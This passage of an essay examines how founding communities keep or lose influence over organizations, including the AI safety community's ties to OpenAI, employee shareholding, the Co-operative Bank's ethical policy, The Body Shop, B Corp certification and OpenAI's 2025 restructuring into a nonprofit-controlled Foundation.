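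Battilana reports a study with Matthew Lee of applicants to a fellowship for new social ventures. Applicants who had worked in both business and the social sector, or whose parents had, were more likely to start an organization that combined the two. The study doesn't show that these organizations kept combining them.

The closest test of that comes from Silicon Valley, where James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed a large sample of young technology companies from the 1990s. They recorded how the founders had first thought about employment, for instance whether to keep people through loyalty or through interesting work. In *Labor Pains* (2001) they found that companies that changed this approach lost more staff, especially among their longest-serving employees, and that higher turnover hurt their later performance.

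So an imprint resists change partly because breaking it harms the organization. But when it breaks, the people who leave are the ones who remember the original arrangement, so the next change meets less resistance. In Hirschman's terms, exit reduces voice. Imprinting can also preserve a young organization's faults, such as secrecy or a habit of hiring friends, for as long as its ideals.

### The AI safety pipeline

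The AI safety community has built more training and career programs than most founding communities. MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22, pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for a few months and pays them a stipend. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity, has given career advice since 2011 and runs a job board. In 2025 it made the risks of advanced AI its main focus.

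In 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, published figures, drawn mostly from public profiles, on people who had finished the program before that year. About 80% were working on AI safety, and roughly 10% were working to make AI more capable, only a handful of them at leading AI companies. Of those in safety work, about a third were at nonprofits and just over a quarter were at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest were mainly independent researchers, academics and government staff. A little over a fifth of all graduates were therefore doing safety work at companies.

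These are good results for a training program, though its own staff did the counting and "AI safety" is a broad label. They are less informative about leverage. A graduate who studies the inner workings of models at a large company may have no say over when the company releases a model. The community's training is also hard to separate from the companies', because many MATS mentors work at the companies that later hire its graduates. A mentor picks the participants, sets the research question and may later recommend someone for a job. Both the community and the companies can pass on their norms this way.

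The community's argument over job advertisements was about whether to use its position as a source of staff at all. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and by several accounts had not given its safety team the computing power it promised. Arnold argued that, with this record, OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and the community should stop sending it people.

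Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs directly related to safety or information security, and he still expected those jobs to be good opportunities to do useful work.

Emerson's question about alternatives applies to hiring. OpenAI can hire ordinary engineers from anywhere, so losing a charity's job board would hardly affect it. It would have more trouble replacing specialists in AI safety, many of whom come from this community. A boycott would therefore do the most damage to the one department the community wants OpenAI to have, which makes Barnes's policy easier to defend. The policy's weakness is that it requires nothing in return. The job board could, for example,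 have listed safety jobs only at companies that publish the terms they impose on departing staff, which would have put modest pressure on those companies.

### What shares do to employees

Training may matter less once employees own part of the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how listed companies lose their scruples. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder would prefer the company to stay clean but sells, knowing that one vote won't decide the matter. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and start polluting before a bidder appears.

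OpenAI and Anthropic had few such shareholders in their early years, and both shielded their boards from the investors they had. But they paid employees partly in shares, and OpenAI gave a stake in its profits to Microsoft, which also supplied its computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They gain from profit as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing something it needs, while an unhappy shareholder can only sell or vote.

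For most employees, the risk that a reckless strategy may cost them their jobs offsets the value of any shares. Losing a job matters less to AI engineers, who could find another within days. The chapter also cites the sale of shares by OpenAI's employees in February 2024, which valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter gives the increase as nearly 300%, but it was about 176%, which is still faster than all but a few salaries rise.

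A hypothetical engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million in shares. If releasing a product now instead of after six more months of testing would raise the share price by 10%, the engineer would gain $300,000, a full year's pay, by agreeing that the product is ready. Nobody would have to lie, and through Emerson's cost reduction the engineer would come to find the case for release more convincing than before.

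The chapter's main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board took back the chief executive it had fired. Some investors who had been about to buy employees' shares were pulling out or considering marking their stakes down to zero. Microsoft promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. The chapter describes its account of motives as speculation. That caveat is necessary because loyalty to a popular chief executive and anger at a board that explained very little would have produced the same threat.

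Shares can also make it easier to resign on principle, because an employee who has already made several million dollars can afford to leave, unlike one with a mortgage and no savings. The effect on a particular person probably depends on whether they have already sold their shares. OpenAI's staff were waiting for a share sale in 2023, and most of Anthropic's can't sell until the spring of 2027, so for now Anthropic's staff have more to lose by falling out with their employer than they will later.

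Hiring altruists may not solve the problem either. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and someone who plans to spend the proceeds on malaria nets has an altruistic reason to want a higher share price. The chapter treats profit as a selfish motive that competes with the mission, but an employee who gives everything away can feel the same pull without feeling selfish.

One remedy the chapter considers is for a company to grant shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over, say, three years. But somebody has to measure safety, and Fried and Reiter's objection to bonuses for "benefiting society" applies here too. The chapter cites research showing that companies set executives' environmental and social targets so that they were nearly always met. The dangers that worry the AI safety community may also appear long after three years, and recruits won't wait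 decades for their pay. According to the chapter, an outside referee, like the trust that appoints directors at Anthropic, would be the most trustworthy judge.

A company could also raise cash to pay its staff, so that it gives them fewer shares. Legal scholars have designed loans for this purpose. One type carries a low interest rate but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute existing shareholders. Another need not be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Both depend on lenders who will accept a poor return to support the mission, and far too few exist to fund an AI company.

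*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes private companies, where traditional shareholders hardly mattered. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, it has faced the pressure that Hart and Zingales described as well as pressure from staff.

### When staff changed a decision

Staff have sometimes pushed a company away from profit. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, most of whom owned Google shares, signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. Maven was a small contract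 for Google, but the October decision meant giving up a real chance of large revenue.

The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped the weapons pledge. Its staff had less power by then. Its parent company had grown from about 99,000 employees at the end of 2018 to more than 180,000, and had laid off some 12,000 people in 2023. After those layoffs, engineers could hardly repeat the threat they had made in 2018. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired dozens of them and kept the contract. The weaker workforce was only one of the changes, since rivals had also started selling AI to armed forces.

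At a small company, leaving may achieve nothing. In 2021 the software firm Basecamp, which David Heinemeier Hansson co-owns, banned political discussion on its internal systems. About a third of its roughly 60 employees left, and the ban stayed. The owners had no outside board to answer to and had offered generous severance pay to anyone who disagreed, so the people most likely to keep arguing took the money and left. OpenAI made a narrower concession in 2024, at little loss to itself. It released former employees from their agreements not to criticize the company after a departing researcher refused to sign one and the terms became public.

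In each of these cases employees had to organize against their employer's commercial interest. OpenAI's staff had a much easier task in 2023, because their demand also suited the investors and Microsoft had offered to hire all of them to continue the same work. Employees who want to leave because their company is moving too fast rarely get such an offer, since few employers will pay hundreds of people to do the same work more slowly. Anthropic's founders had to start their own company, then raise money and hire strangers.

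## Do customers and reputation hold a company to its origins?

Customers who dislike where a company is going can take their money elsewhere, much as employees can resign. A company can replace its founding staff but always needs customers, so reputation could in principle protect a mission long after commercial independence. This is hard to achieve, because enough customers have to value the mission, notice when the company breaks it, and have somewhere else to go. Most customers learn of a breach from campaigners while the company denies it, so they also have to believe the campaigners.

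### An ethical policy that paid

Britain's Co-operative Bank, founded in 1872, grew out of the co-operative movement, a network of shops and other businesses owned by their customers. One of the movement's societies owned the bank, which was never a co-operative itself. In June 1992 it announced that it would refuse business from companies involved in fur, tobacco, blood sports, factory farming or testing cosmetics on animals. Vaughan (1993) reported in *Co-op Bank sees surge in business* that deposits grew by 13% that year, compared with the usual 4% to 5%, though some of the growth came from a popular free gold card. The bank had about 1.5 million personal customers and knew of only 25 customers who had left over the policy, among them factory farmers and the masters of local hunts.

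Customers who joined the Co-op Bank for its ethics became a second founding community, 120 years after the first. They had no votes, but the bank estimated that ethically motivated customers brought in £30 million of its £122.5 million profit in 2002, according to The Independent's *Co-op Bank's ethical stance adds £25.6m to profits*. Refusing business and running the policy cost £4.4 million.

Dropping the policy would therefore have saved £4.4 million and put £30 million at risk. It would have paid only if the bank lost less than about 15% of the profit from those customers. If half of them had heard about the change, half of those had believed the critics, and half of those had switched banks, the bank would have lost 12.5% and come out slightly ahead. So even a cheap policy with devoted customers isn't entirely safe, and £30 million is probably too high an estimate of the risk, because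 some of those customers would have banked there anyway.

The policy may have cost so little because the bank refused business it would never have won. The Conversation's *Why the Co-op Bank is better off ditching its ethical brand* called the ethics largely "window dressing", since a small bank was unlikely to have arms manufacturers as customers. But the bank reported losing more than £1.1 million in 2002 by refusing companies that extract fossil fuels, so it did give up some income.

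### Hedge funds and a customers' campaign

In 2013 the Co-operative Bank revealed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall, partly caused by bad property loans. Hedge funds and other private investors took 70% of the bank in a rescue, and the Co-operative Group kept 30%. That October some customers started a campaign called Save Our Bank, with support from the magazine *Ethical Consumer*. It asked customers to stay and press the new owners to keep the bank's ethical policy, and 10,000 people signed up within a few months.

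Save Our Bank understood that customers' objections would carry little weight unless they could threaten to leave. Its *Sticking with the bank* explained the strategy by noting that "without customers the bank would be dead". In December 2013 the campaign told supporters that "economic rationalists" like hedge funds would listen only if customers had a credible plan for a mass switch, but they had no such plan. Triodos, the closest ethical rival, offered no current accounts in Britain until 2017, and the large banks had nothing similar.

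Many customers left anyway. The Irish Times' *Co-operative Bank narrows losses* (2014) reported that about 38,000 current account holders left in the first half of 2014 and 9,700 joined. The net loss was under 2% of the total, according to The Co-operative Bank's *Interim Financial Report 2014* (2014), and more than 73,000 customers and staff took part in a poll on the ethical policy that June. In the first half of 2017, when the bank was short of capital again, it lost about 25,000 more accounts and £400 million in savings (International Business Times' *Troubled Co-op Bank loses another 25,000 customers*). Nobody knows how many customers left over ethics. Fear for their savings and a drugs scandal involving the former chairman would also have driven some away.

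The campaign also wanted legal protection. As part of the rescue, the bank wrote co-operative values into its articles of association (a British company's constitution) for the first time. Save Our Bank objected in its *Press Release* (2013) that the draft didn't mention the ethical policy by name or require an outside audit. The objection still applies to The Co-operative Bank's *Articles of Association* (2025). They commit the bank to doing business in a manner "informed by the established values of the co-operative movement", but only "to the extent practicable". Directors must have regard to ethical policies "as approved and adopted by the board from time to time", so if the board weakened the policy, directors would have to consider the weaker version.

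Customers couldn't enforce even this, because a company's articles bind only the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can usually change them with three-quarters of the votes. The Co-operative Group's 30% stake was enough to block a change, but it fell to about 20% in 2014 and to nothing in 2017. The clause survived anyway, presumably because the investors wanted to sell the bank one day and its ethical reputation was one of the few things that set it apart.

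### Three refusals out of 297

In 2015 the bank published a new policy that kept all its earlier commitments and added a ban on payday lenders. The campaign took some credit, having persuaded the chief executive to promise publicly that no commitment would be dropped. But he had already told investors that values and ethics were a key reason customers chose the bank. Managers probably wanted to keep the policy anyway, so the 2015 result is weak evidence of leverage.

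A better test is the campaign's demand for outside audits of how the bank applied the policy, which the bank kept putting off. These audits stopped around 2012, and the campaign asked for one in 2013. The Customer Union for Ethical Banking, the co-operative that grew out of the campaign and now has 1,200 members, says the bank agreed in 2021 to bring them back. In 2026 the bank was still reviewing the matter.

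The audit matters because customers can't see whom a bank turns away, so they can't tell whether a fall in refusals reflects better applicants or lower standards. In 2025 the bank refused 3 of the 297 businesses that staff referred for ethical screening, the Customer Union for Ethical Banking reported, compared with 35 refusals in 2011 and 42 in 2012. The bank says that unsuitable companies now know not to apply and that it has moved toward small businesses, which are less likely to break the policy. The second reason is plausible, since the bank shed large corporate customers in 2014. The union doubts that companies' awareness of the policy could explain such a large fall.

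### Back to a mutual

Coventry Building Society, a mutual, completed its £780 million purchase of the Co-op Bank on January 1, 2025 (Tuahene (2025), *Cov BS completes buyout of Co-op Bank*). The bank had 2.5 million individual customers and nearly 100,000 small and medium-sized business customers (Co-operative News, *Coventry Building Society completes takeover of the Co-op Bank*). The Save Our Bank campaign, which had wanted a return to co-operative ownership since 2013, retired its name.

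Customers did not cause the sale. When Coventry made its bid, the union had only just raised money to plan a customer-owned stake that would be built up over ten years. The investors sold because they had always meant to, and a different bidder could have won. Customers may have helped indirectly, because their loyalty made the bank a natural fit for a mutual.

Their influence on the merger since then has been modest. The Customer Union for Ethical Banking complained in its *Newsletter October 2026* (2026) that the bank's announcement of its legal transfer to Coventry had not mentioned the ethical policy. By the following month the bank had confirmed in writing that the policy would be part of the merged group's governance, with a consultation in 2027 on an updated version, according to the union's *Newsletter 13 November 2026* (2026). The union had also hoped that the bank would adopt Coventry's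 target of net zero emissions by 2040, but the group chose 2050 for both the bank and Coventry.

Hadfield (2026), in *High Court approves transfer of Co-op Bank to Coventry Building Society*, reported that the transfer should take effect on January 1, 2027, and that the bank will keep its name. Many customers will become members of the building society. After more than 150 years, people who bank with the Co-operative Bank will be able to vote on how their bank is run.

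### The Body Shop's four sales

The Body Shop also sold its customers an ethical stance, and they reacted almost at once when its owner changed. Anita Roddick opened the first shop in 1976 and made the company known for campaigning against animal testing. In March 2006 she sold it for £652 million to L'Oréal, which still tested on animals and was 26% owned by Nestlé, the target of a long boycott over baby milk. 3BL Media reported that the business would keep its own head office and that Roddick would stay as a consultant.

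The Independent followed the reaction through BrandIndex, a daily survey of public opinion of more than 1,000 brands. Within three weeks the company's satisfaction score had fallen 11 points to 14, its "buzz" score 10 points to minus 4, and its general impression score only 3 points to 19 (NZ Herald). The shops were selling the same products as a month earlier, so the drop in satisfaction must mostly have reflected opinions of the new owner. However, the survey measured opinions rather than purchases, and L'Oréal kept the company for eleven years. In 2017 the Brazilian group Natura bought it for about €1 billion, slightly more than L'Oréal had paid.

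Natura had a good ethical reputation of its own, but it was a worse owner financially. Its 2019 takeover of Avon left it with heavy debts. After interest rates rose, it sold The Body Shop to the private equity firm Aurelius for £207 million, less than a quarter of what it had paid. The British business went into administration, a form of insolvency, in February 2024, within three months of the sale. That September the investment firm Auréa bought what was left, including 113 British shops.

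The ban on animal testing lasted through all of this. Even AURELIUS (2023) advertised its purchase as a pioneer of "cruelty-free and ethical beauty products". But the ban no longer set the company apart, because the European Union had prohibited the sale of cosmetics tested on animals in 2013 and competitors made similar promises. AUT's *Brand activism and business success* described sustainability as moving from a "nice-to-have" to a basic requirement. Because Roddick's cause had partly succeeded, customers had less reason to choose The Body Shop.

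### What boycotts achieve

Studies of sales suggest that boycotts have less effect than their publicity implies. In 2003 many Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. The economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated from supermarket data that sales fell by 26% at the worst point and by 13% over six months. Orley Ashenfelter and two colleagues examined sales of nearly 4,700 wines and found no boycott effect. Sales of French wine peak around Christmas and drop every spring, and it had already been losing American customers for years.

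A boycott can even raise sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells Latin American foods, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied household purchases and found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks.

Boycotts can change a company's decisions without much effect on sales, because managers also worry about publicity. Monroe Friedman looked at 90 American boycotts from the 1970s and judged that about a quarter had at least partly achieved their aims. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give way when the press paid attention and when their sales or reputation had already declined. This suggests that a founding community's boycott is less likely to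 work just after commercial independence, when the company is usually doing well.

The closest evidence on acquisitions of admired brands comes from beer. Justin Frake found in 2017 that drinkers rated craft beers lower after a large brewer bought the brewery. But lower ratings are weak evidence of lost sales, and an independent brewery is not quite an ethical cause.

These findings fit what lasted at the bank and The Body Shop. Customers bought a product partly because of a specific promise, such as no animal testing, and an owner who broke it would have damaged what they had paid for. A label or published policy also gives campaigners something definite to cite. Customers have less influence over a sale of the company, because a few shareholders agree to it before customers hear about it, and reversing it would cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Customers also have trouble defending a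 company's political positions because those positions divide them, as Goya's did. Ben & Jerry's kept growing while its independent directors lost their say over what the brand could criticize.

### Etsy and the B Corp label

Some companies seek certification as B Corps from B Lab, an American nonprofit founded in 2006. Until recently, a company needed at least 80 out of 200 points on a questionnaire about how it treated workers, suppliers, customers and the environment, and it had to renew its certification regularly. It also had to change its legal documents so that directors would consider all these groups. Under new standards published in 2025, a company must instead meet minimum requirements in each of several areas, including climate, human rights and fair work, so a high score in one area can't make up for neglect in another.

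The legal requirement gives the label more force than an ordinary award, and it is also why Etsy gave up the label. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had been certified since 2012 and went public in 2015 at $16 a share. By March 2017 the shares traded 37% below that price, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018), and the investor Black-and-White Capital urged the board in a letter to consider options such as a sale. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff that spring and summer.

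To keep its certification, Etsy would have had to become a benefit corporation. Silverman declined, calling the conversion "complicated, and untested" for a listed company (EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*). His concern was reasonable, since no listed American company made that change until 2021, and in 2017 it required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. But keeping the certification also depended on the investors it was supposed to restrain, and they were unlikely to vote for the change after just pushing out a chief executive over profits.

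Giving up the label had no visible commercial cost for Etsy, whose revenue rose from $441 million in 2017 to $604 million in 2018. The craftspeople who had built the marketplace had little leverage because the buyers were on Etsy. When the company raised its commission from 5% to 6.5% in 2022, tens of thousands of people signed a petition and some sellers closed their shops for a week, but Etsy kept the increase. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argued that social commitments had never been the company's problem, and Etsy did keep some of them, including a program to offset emissions from shipping.

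Dr. Bronner's, a family-owned California soap company with one of the highest scores of any B Corp, left for nearly the opposite reason. In February 2025 it announced that it would let its certification lapse that year, objecting that B Lab had certified parts of multinationals, including Nestlé's coffee brand Nespresso and Unilever's business in Australia and New Zealand, without requiring strict enough standards throughout their supply chains. Dr. Bronner's thought large companies were now benefiting from a label that small companies with a cause had made meaningful.

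B Lab's incentives support that suspicion, because its fees rise with a company's sales. The case for admitting multinationals is that a small improvement at Unilever may do more good than perfect conduct at a soap maker. Dr. Bronner's had little leverage as one of more than 9,000 certified companies. It could leave easily because it also used other labels, such as organic and fair trade. Emerson would have expected the least dependent member to leave first. Its departure left B Lab with one fewer company pressing for stricter rules.

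### When the community becomes a liability

Reputation can also work against a founding community, if a company loses more by being associated with its members than it earns from their business. After its rescue, the Co-operative Bank closed the accounts of groups campaigning in solidarity with Palestine, Cuba and Nicaragua, the kind of customers its ethical policy had attracted. Banks everywhere were dropping customers who might expose them to fines over money laundering or terrorist finance, and small charities with foreign links brought in almost no profit.

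After a vote by its members, Amnesty International, which had raised several million pounds through its partnership with the Co-operative Bank, asked two specialists to investigate the account closures. Keatinge and Keen (2016), in *Study of the Co-operative Bank's Closure of Accounts of Not-for-Profit Organisations*, found that at least 400 account holders had suffered. Some of the campaign groups said they had rarely or never sent money abroad and that the bank had asked them little about their work. The bank argued that breaking financial rules would itself be unethical. Keatinge and Keen accepted that it was under pressure, since a large fine might have destroyed it, but concluded that it had clearly failed to meet its own standards of honesty and fairness.

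The complaint carried weight because Amnesty made it and the bank wanted to keep Amnesty's endorsement. A small solidarity group could not easily have shown that the bank was wrong about its risks. The bank set up an "Exit Forum" to look for alternatives before closing an account, and Keatinge and Keen thought no other big British bank had one.

A company can also distance itself from its early supporters without closing anyone's account, as Anthropic did when its leaders publicly played down their ties to effective altruism. That is easier than closing accounts, and outsiders find it harder to challenge. Ten years after the closures, many of the 805 supporters who answered a survey by the Customer Union for Ethical Banking were still asking the bank to acknowledge publicly what it had done to the Palestine campaigners. Nearly all of them had stayed with the bank, and 94% gave its ethics,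 co-operative identity or both as the reason.

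## What did the AI safety community keep at OpenAI?

The AI safety community started with a large donor, sympathetic directors and many of the researchers OpenAI would have found hardest to replace, whereas the Co-operative Bank's customers never had a vote or a seat on its board. The community had lost most of these advantages by the end of 2024. OpenAI then tried to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but the nonprofit kept part of that control because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

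### A grant and a board seat

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology investors. Donors eventually gave about $130 million. Musk gave $44 million of that, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. The grant was nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever received, and OpenAI still depended on donations when it was made.

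That short period ended in 2019, when Altman said donations could no longer support OpenAI's ambitions, as ProMarket recounts, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could collect at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above the cap. The new company raised a little over $100 million, and then Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the Open Philanthropy grant.

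The community kept its place on the board longer than its financial leverage. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but by 2023 its six directors included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who had sat on the British board of Effective Ventures. They had a third of the votes on a board that could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft had just promised the company another $10 billion. But the other directors had approved their appointments, and no outside group had the right to fill their seats if they left.

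### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired Altman as chief executive. Toner and McCauley voted with Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave almost no details. In 2024, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

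The evidence is mixed for the common view that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product. Some employees worried that OpenAI was rushing its products, but the directors' own complaints were largely about Altman's honesty and treatment of staff. A law firm hired by the next board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. That board had reasons to welcome the finding, but Toner and McCauley also put honesty at the center of their account.

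Safety researchers joined the staff revolt that followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Jan Leike, who co-led the team studying how to control future AI systems, publicly called on the board to resign. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

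The safety researchers did not support the directors closest to their community, whether because of the pending share sale or because the directors had explained so little.

The departing directors won some terms. Altman returned without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed, and the new board agreed to an outside investigation. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on that first new board. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the "double trouble" argument, said that Altman had selected the current board. That oversimplifies how the first three directors were chosen, since the two sides negotiated their appointments, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and has been a director during the later appointments.

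Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board, and the community had no claim on the empty places.

### Researchers who left

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team led by Sutskever and Leike a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team. John Schulman, another co-founder, also moved to Anthropic that August. Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for advanced AI, left in October, and OpenAI dissolved his team too.

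As far as outsiders know, these departures did not stop any product. But two weeks after Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of directors. Altman was a member until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and the committee gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI did not attribute these changes to the resignations, and it was also facing questions from senators and journalists, but the timing suggests that the resignations contributed. The committee later became central to the power the nonprofit kept.

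The dispute over exit agreements had a clearer result. Departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused, even though his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI dropped the clause and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

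That let people who knew the company well speak about it. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against a new plan to end the nonprofit's control. They argued that the nonprofit structure had been essential to recruiting them. Obsolete reported that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff.

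### The plan to end nonprofit control

After OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, investors wanted assurance that a nonprofit board could not do the same thing again. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back, with interest, if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In a $40 billion round the next spring, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion unless it finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

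In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for a minority of the shares and run charitable programs in fields such as health and education.

| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit | The shareholders, of whom the nonprofit would be one | The nonprofit, through special shares |
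| What the nonprofit receives | Everything above the investors' caps | A minority of the shares | About 26% of the shares, with rights to more |
| Who decides on safety | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | A committee of the nonprofit's board can overrule the company |

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge the plan because the charitable-asset rule applied to the nonprofit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser for the review.

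Two groups of outsiders pressed the officials to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 mostly Californian nonprofits, unions and foundations, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on April 9, 2025, because it worried that private investors would get charitable assets too cheaply. Later that month, former OpenAI employees, academics and civic leaders published an open letter arguing that the plan would remove the safeguards for OpenAI's original purpose. Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists behind the phrase "amoral drift", signed it.

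Legislation was less helpful to the community. A California bill would have blocked OpenAI's conversion, but legislators amended it, without explanation, to cover aircraft liens instead.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still rejected much of the criticism, telling Bonta that it valued the work of civic leaders but that their petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

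### What the two states secured

The states announced the final terms on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, though the agreements don't make that right exclusive. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

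The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend all the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

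The company must also give the Foundation reasonable staff and technology free of charge, publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and meet with Bonta's office every quarter.

The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the state has no veto under the agreement, so Attorney General Bonta or a successor would have to object in court. The trustees of Reuters also had a special share, and they waived their first principle when a merger looked attractive.

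Another gap is that the company's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Cutting the testing of a model from six weeks to two would plainly be a safety decision. But if OpenAI doubled its budget for training more powerful models, its directors could call that a commercial decision and consider profit, although the effect on safety might be much larger.

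The nonprofit also gave up its claim on very large profits. In a simplified example, investors put in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so they are paid first but can collect at most $1 billion.

| Total profit paid out (invented figures) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nothing | $0.26 billion |
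| $1.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The new arrangement pays the nonprofit more than the old one would if OpenAI does moderately well, and much less if it does extraordinarily well. Investors' actual caps varied, and the sums were far larger. But the cap was meant for a future in which one company's AI produced enormous wealth, the same future that most concerned the AI safety community.

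### Two directors out of eleven

The Foundation's directors appoint the company's board, and nearly all of them also sit on it, so they appoint themselves and supervise their own decisions. The agreement required a second director to join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both of its boards. Each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. On September 9 OpenAI met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, who has very close ties to the AI safety community. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a safety research nonprofit, and later advised the US government on AI safety. He was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant.

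Fried complained in June that all the directors who cared about safety were gone, and Christiano's appointment partly addresses that complaint. But nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards and can outvote Kolter and Christiano. Like Karnofsky's seat, the appointment also gave the community no right to choose the next director.

The Foundation has money of its own, which the directors of Ben & Jerry's never had. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. The total, $167 billion, is more than any other American charity has. The New York Times reported these figures from a tax filing in December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report.

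This wealth also gives the Foundation a reason to protect the share price. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, roughly 40 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. The Hershey trust has the same conflict. But as Bracy noted, the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and keep control through Class N. Selling would reduce the conflict.

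### The critics' grades

The coalition behind the open letter went through the agreements point by point in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) graded 20 commitments:

| Grade | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the attorneys general, training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Protecting teenagers |
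| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Putting only the mission first on safety, staff for the nonprofit |
| Uncertain or still to be decided | 3 | Second nonprofit-only director, first yearly report |

This table predates Christiano's appointment, which settled one of the open items. The critics found no clear breach, but eight of the passes are presumed because outsiders can't see what happens. The coalition found no evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps the committee's part-time directors oversee the company.

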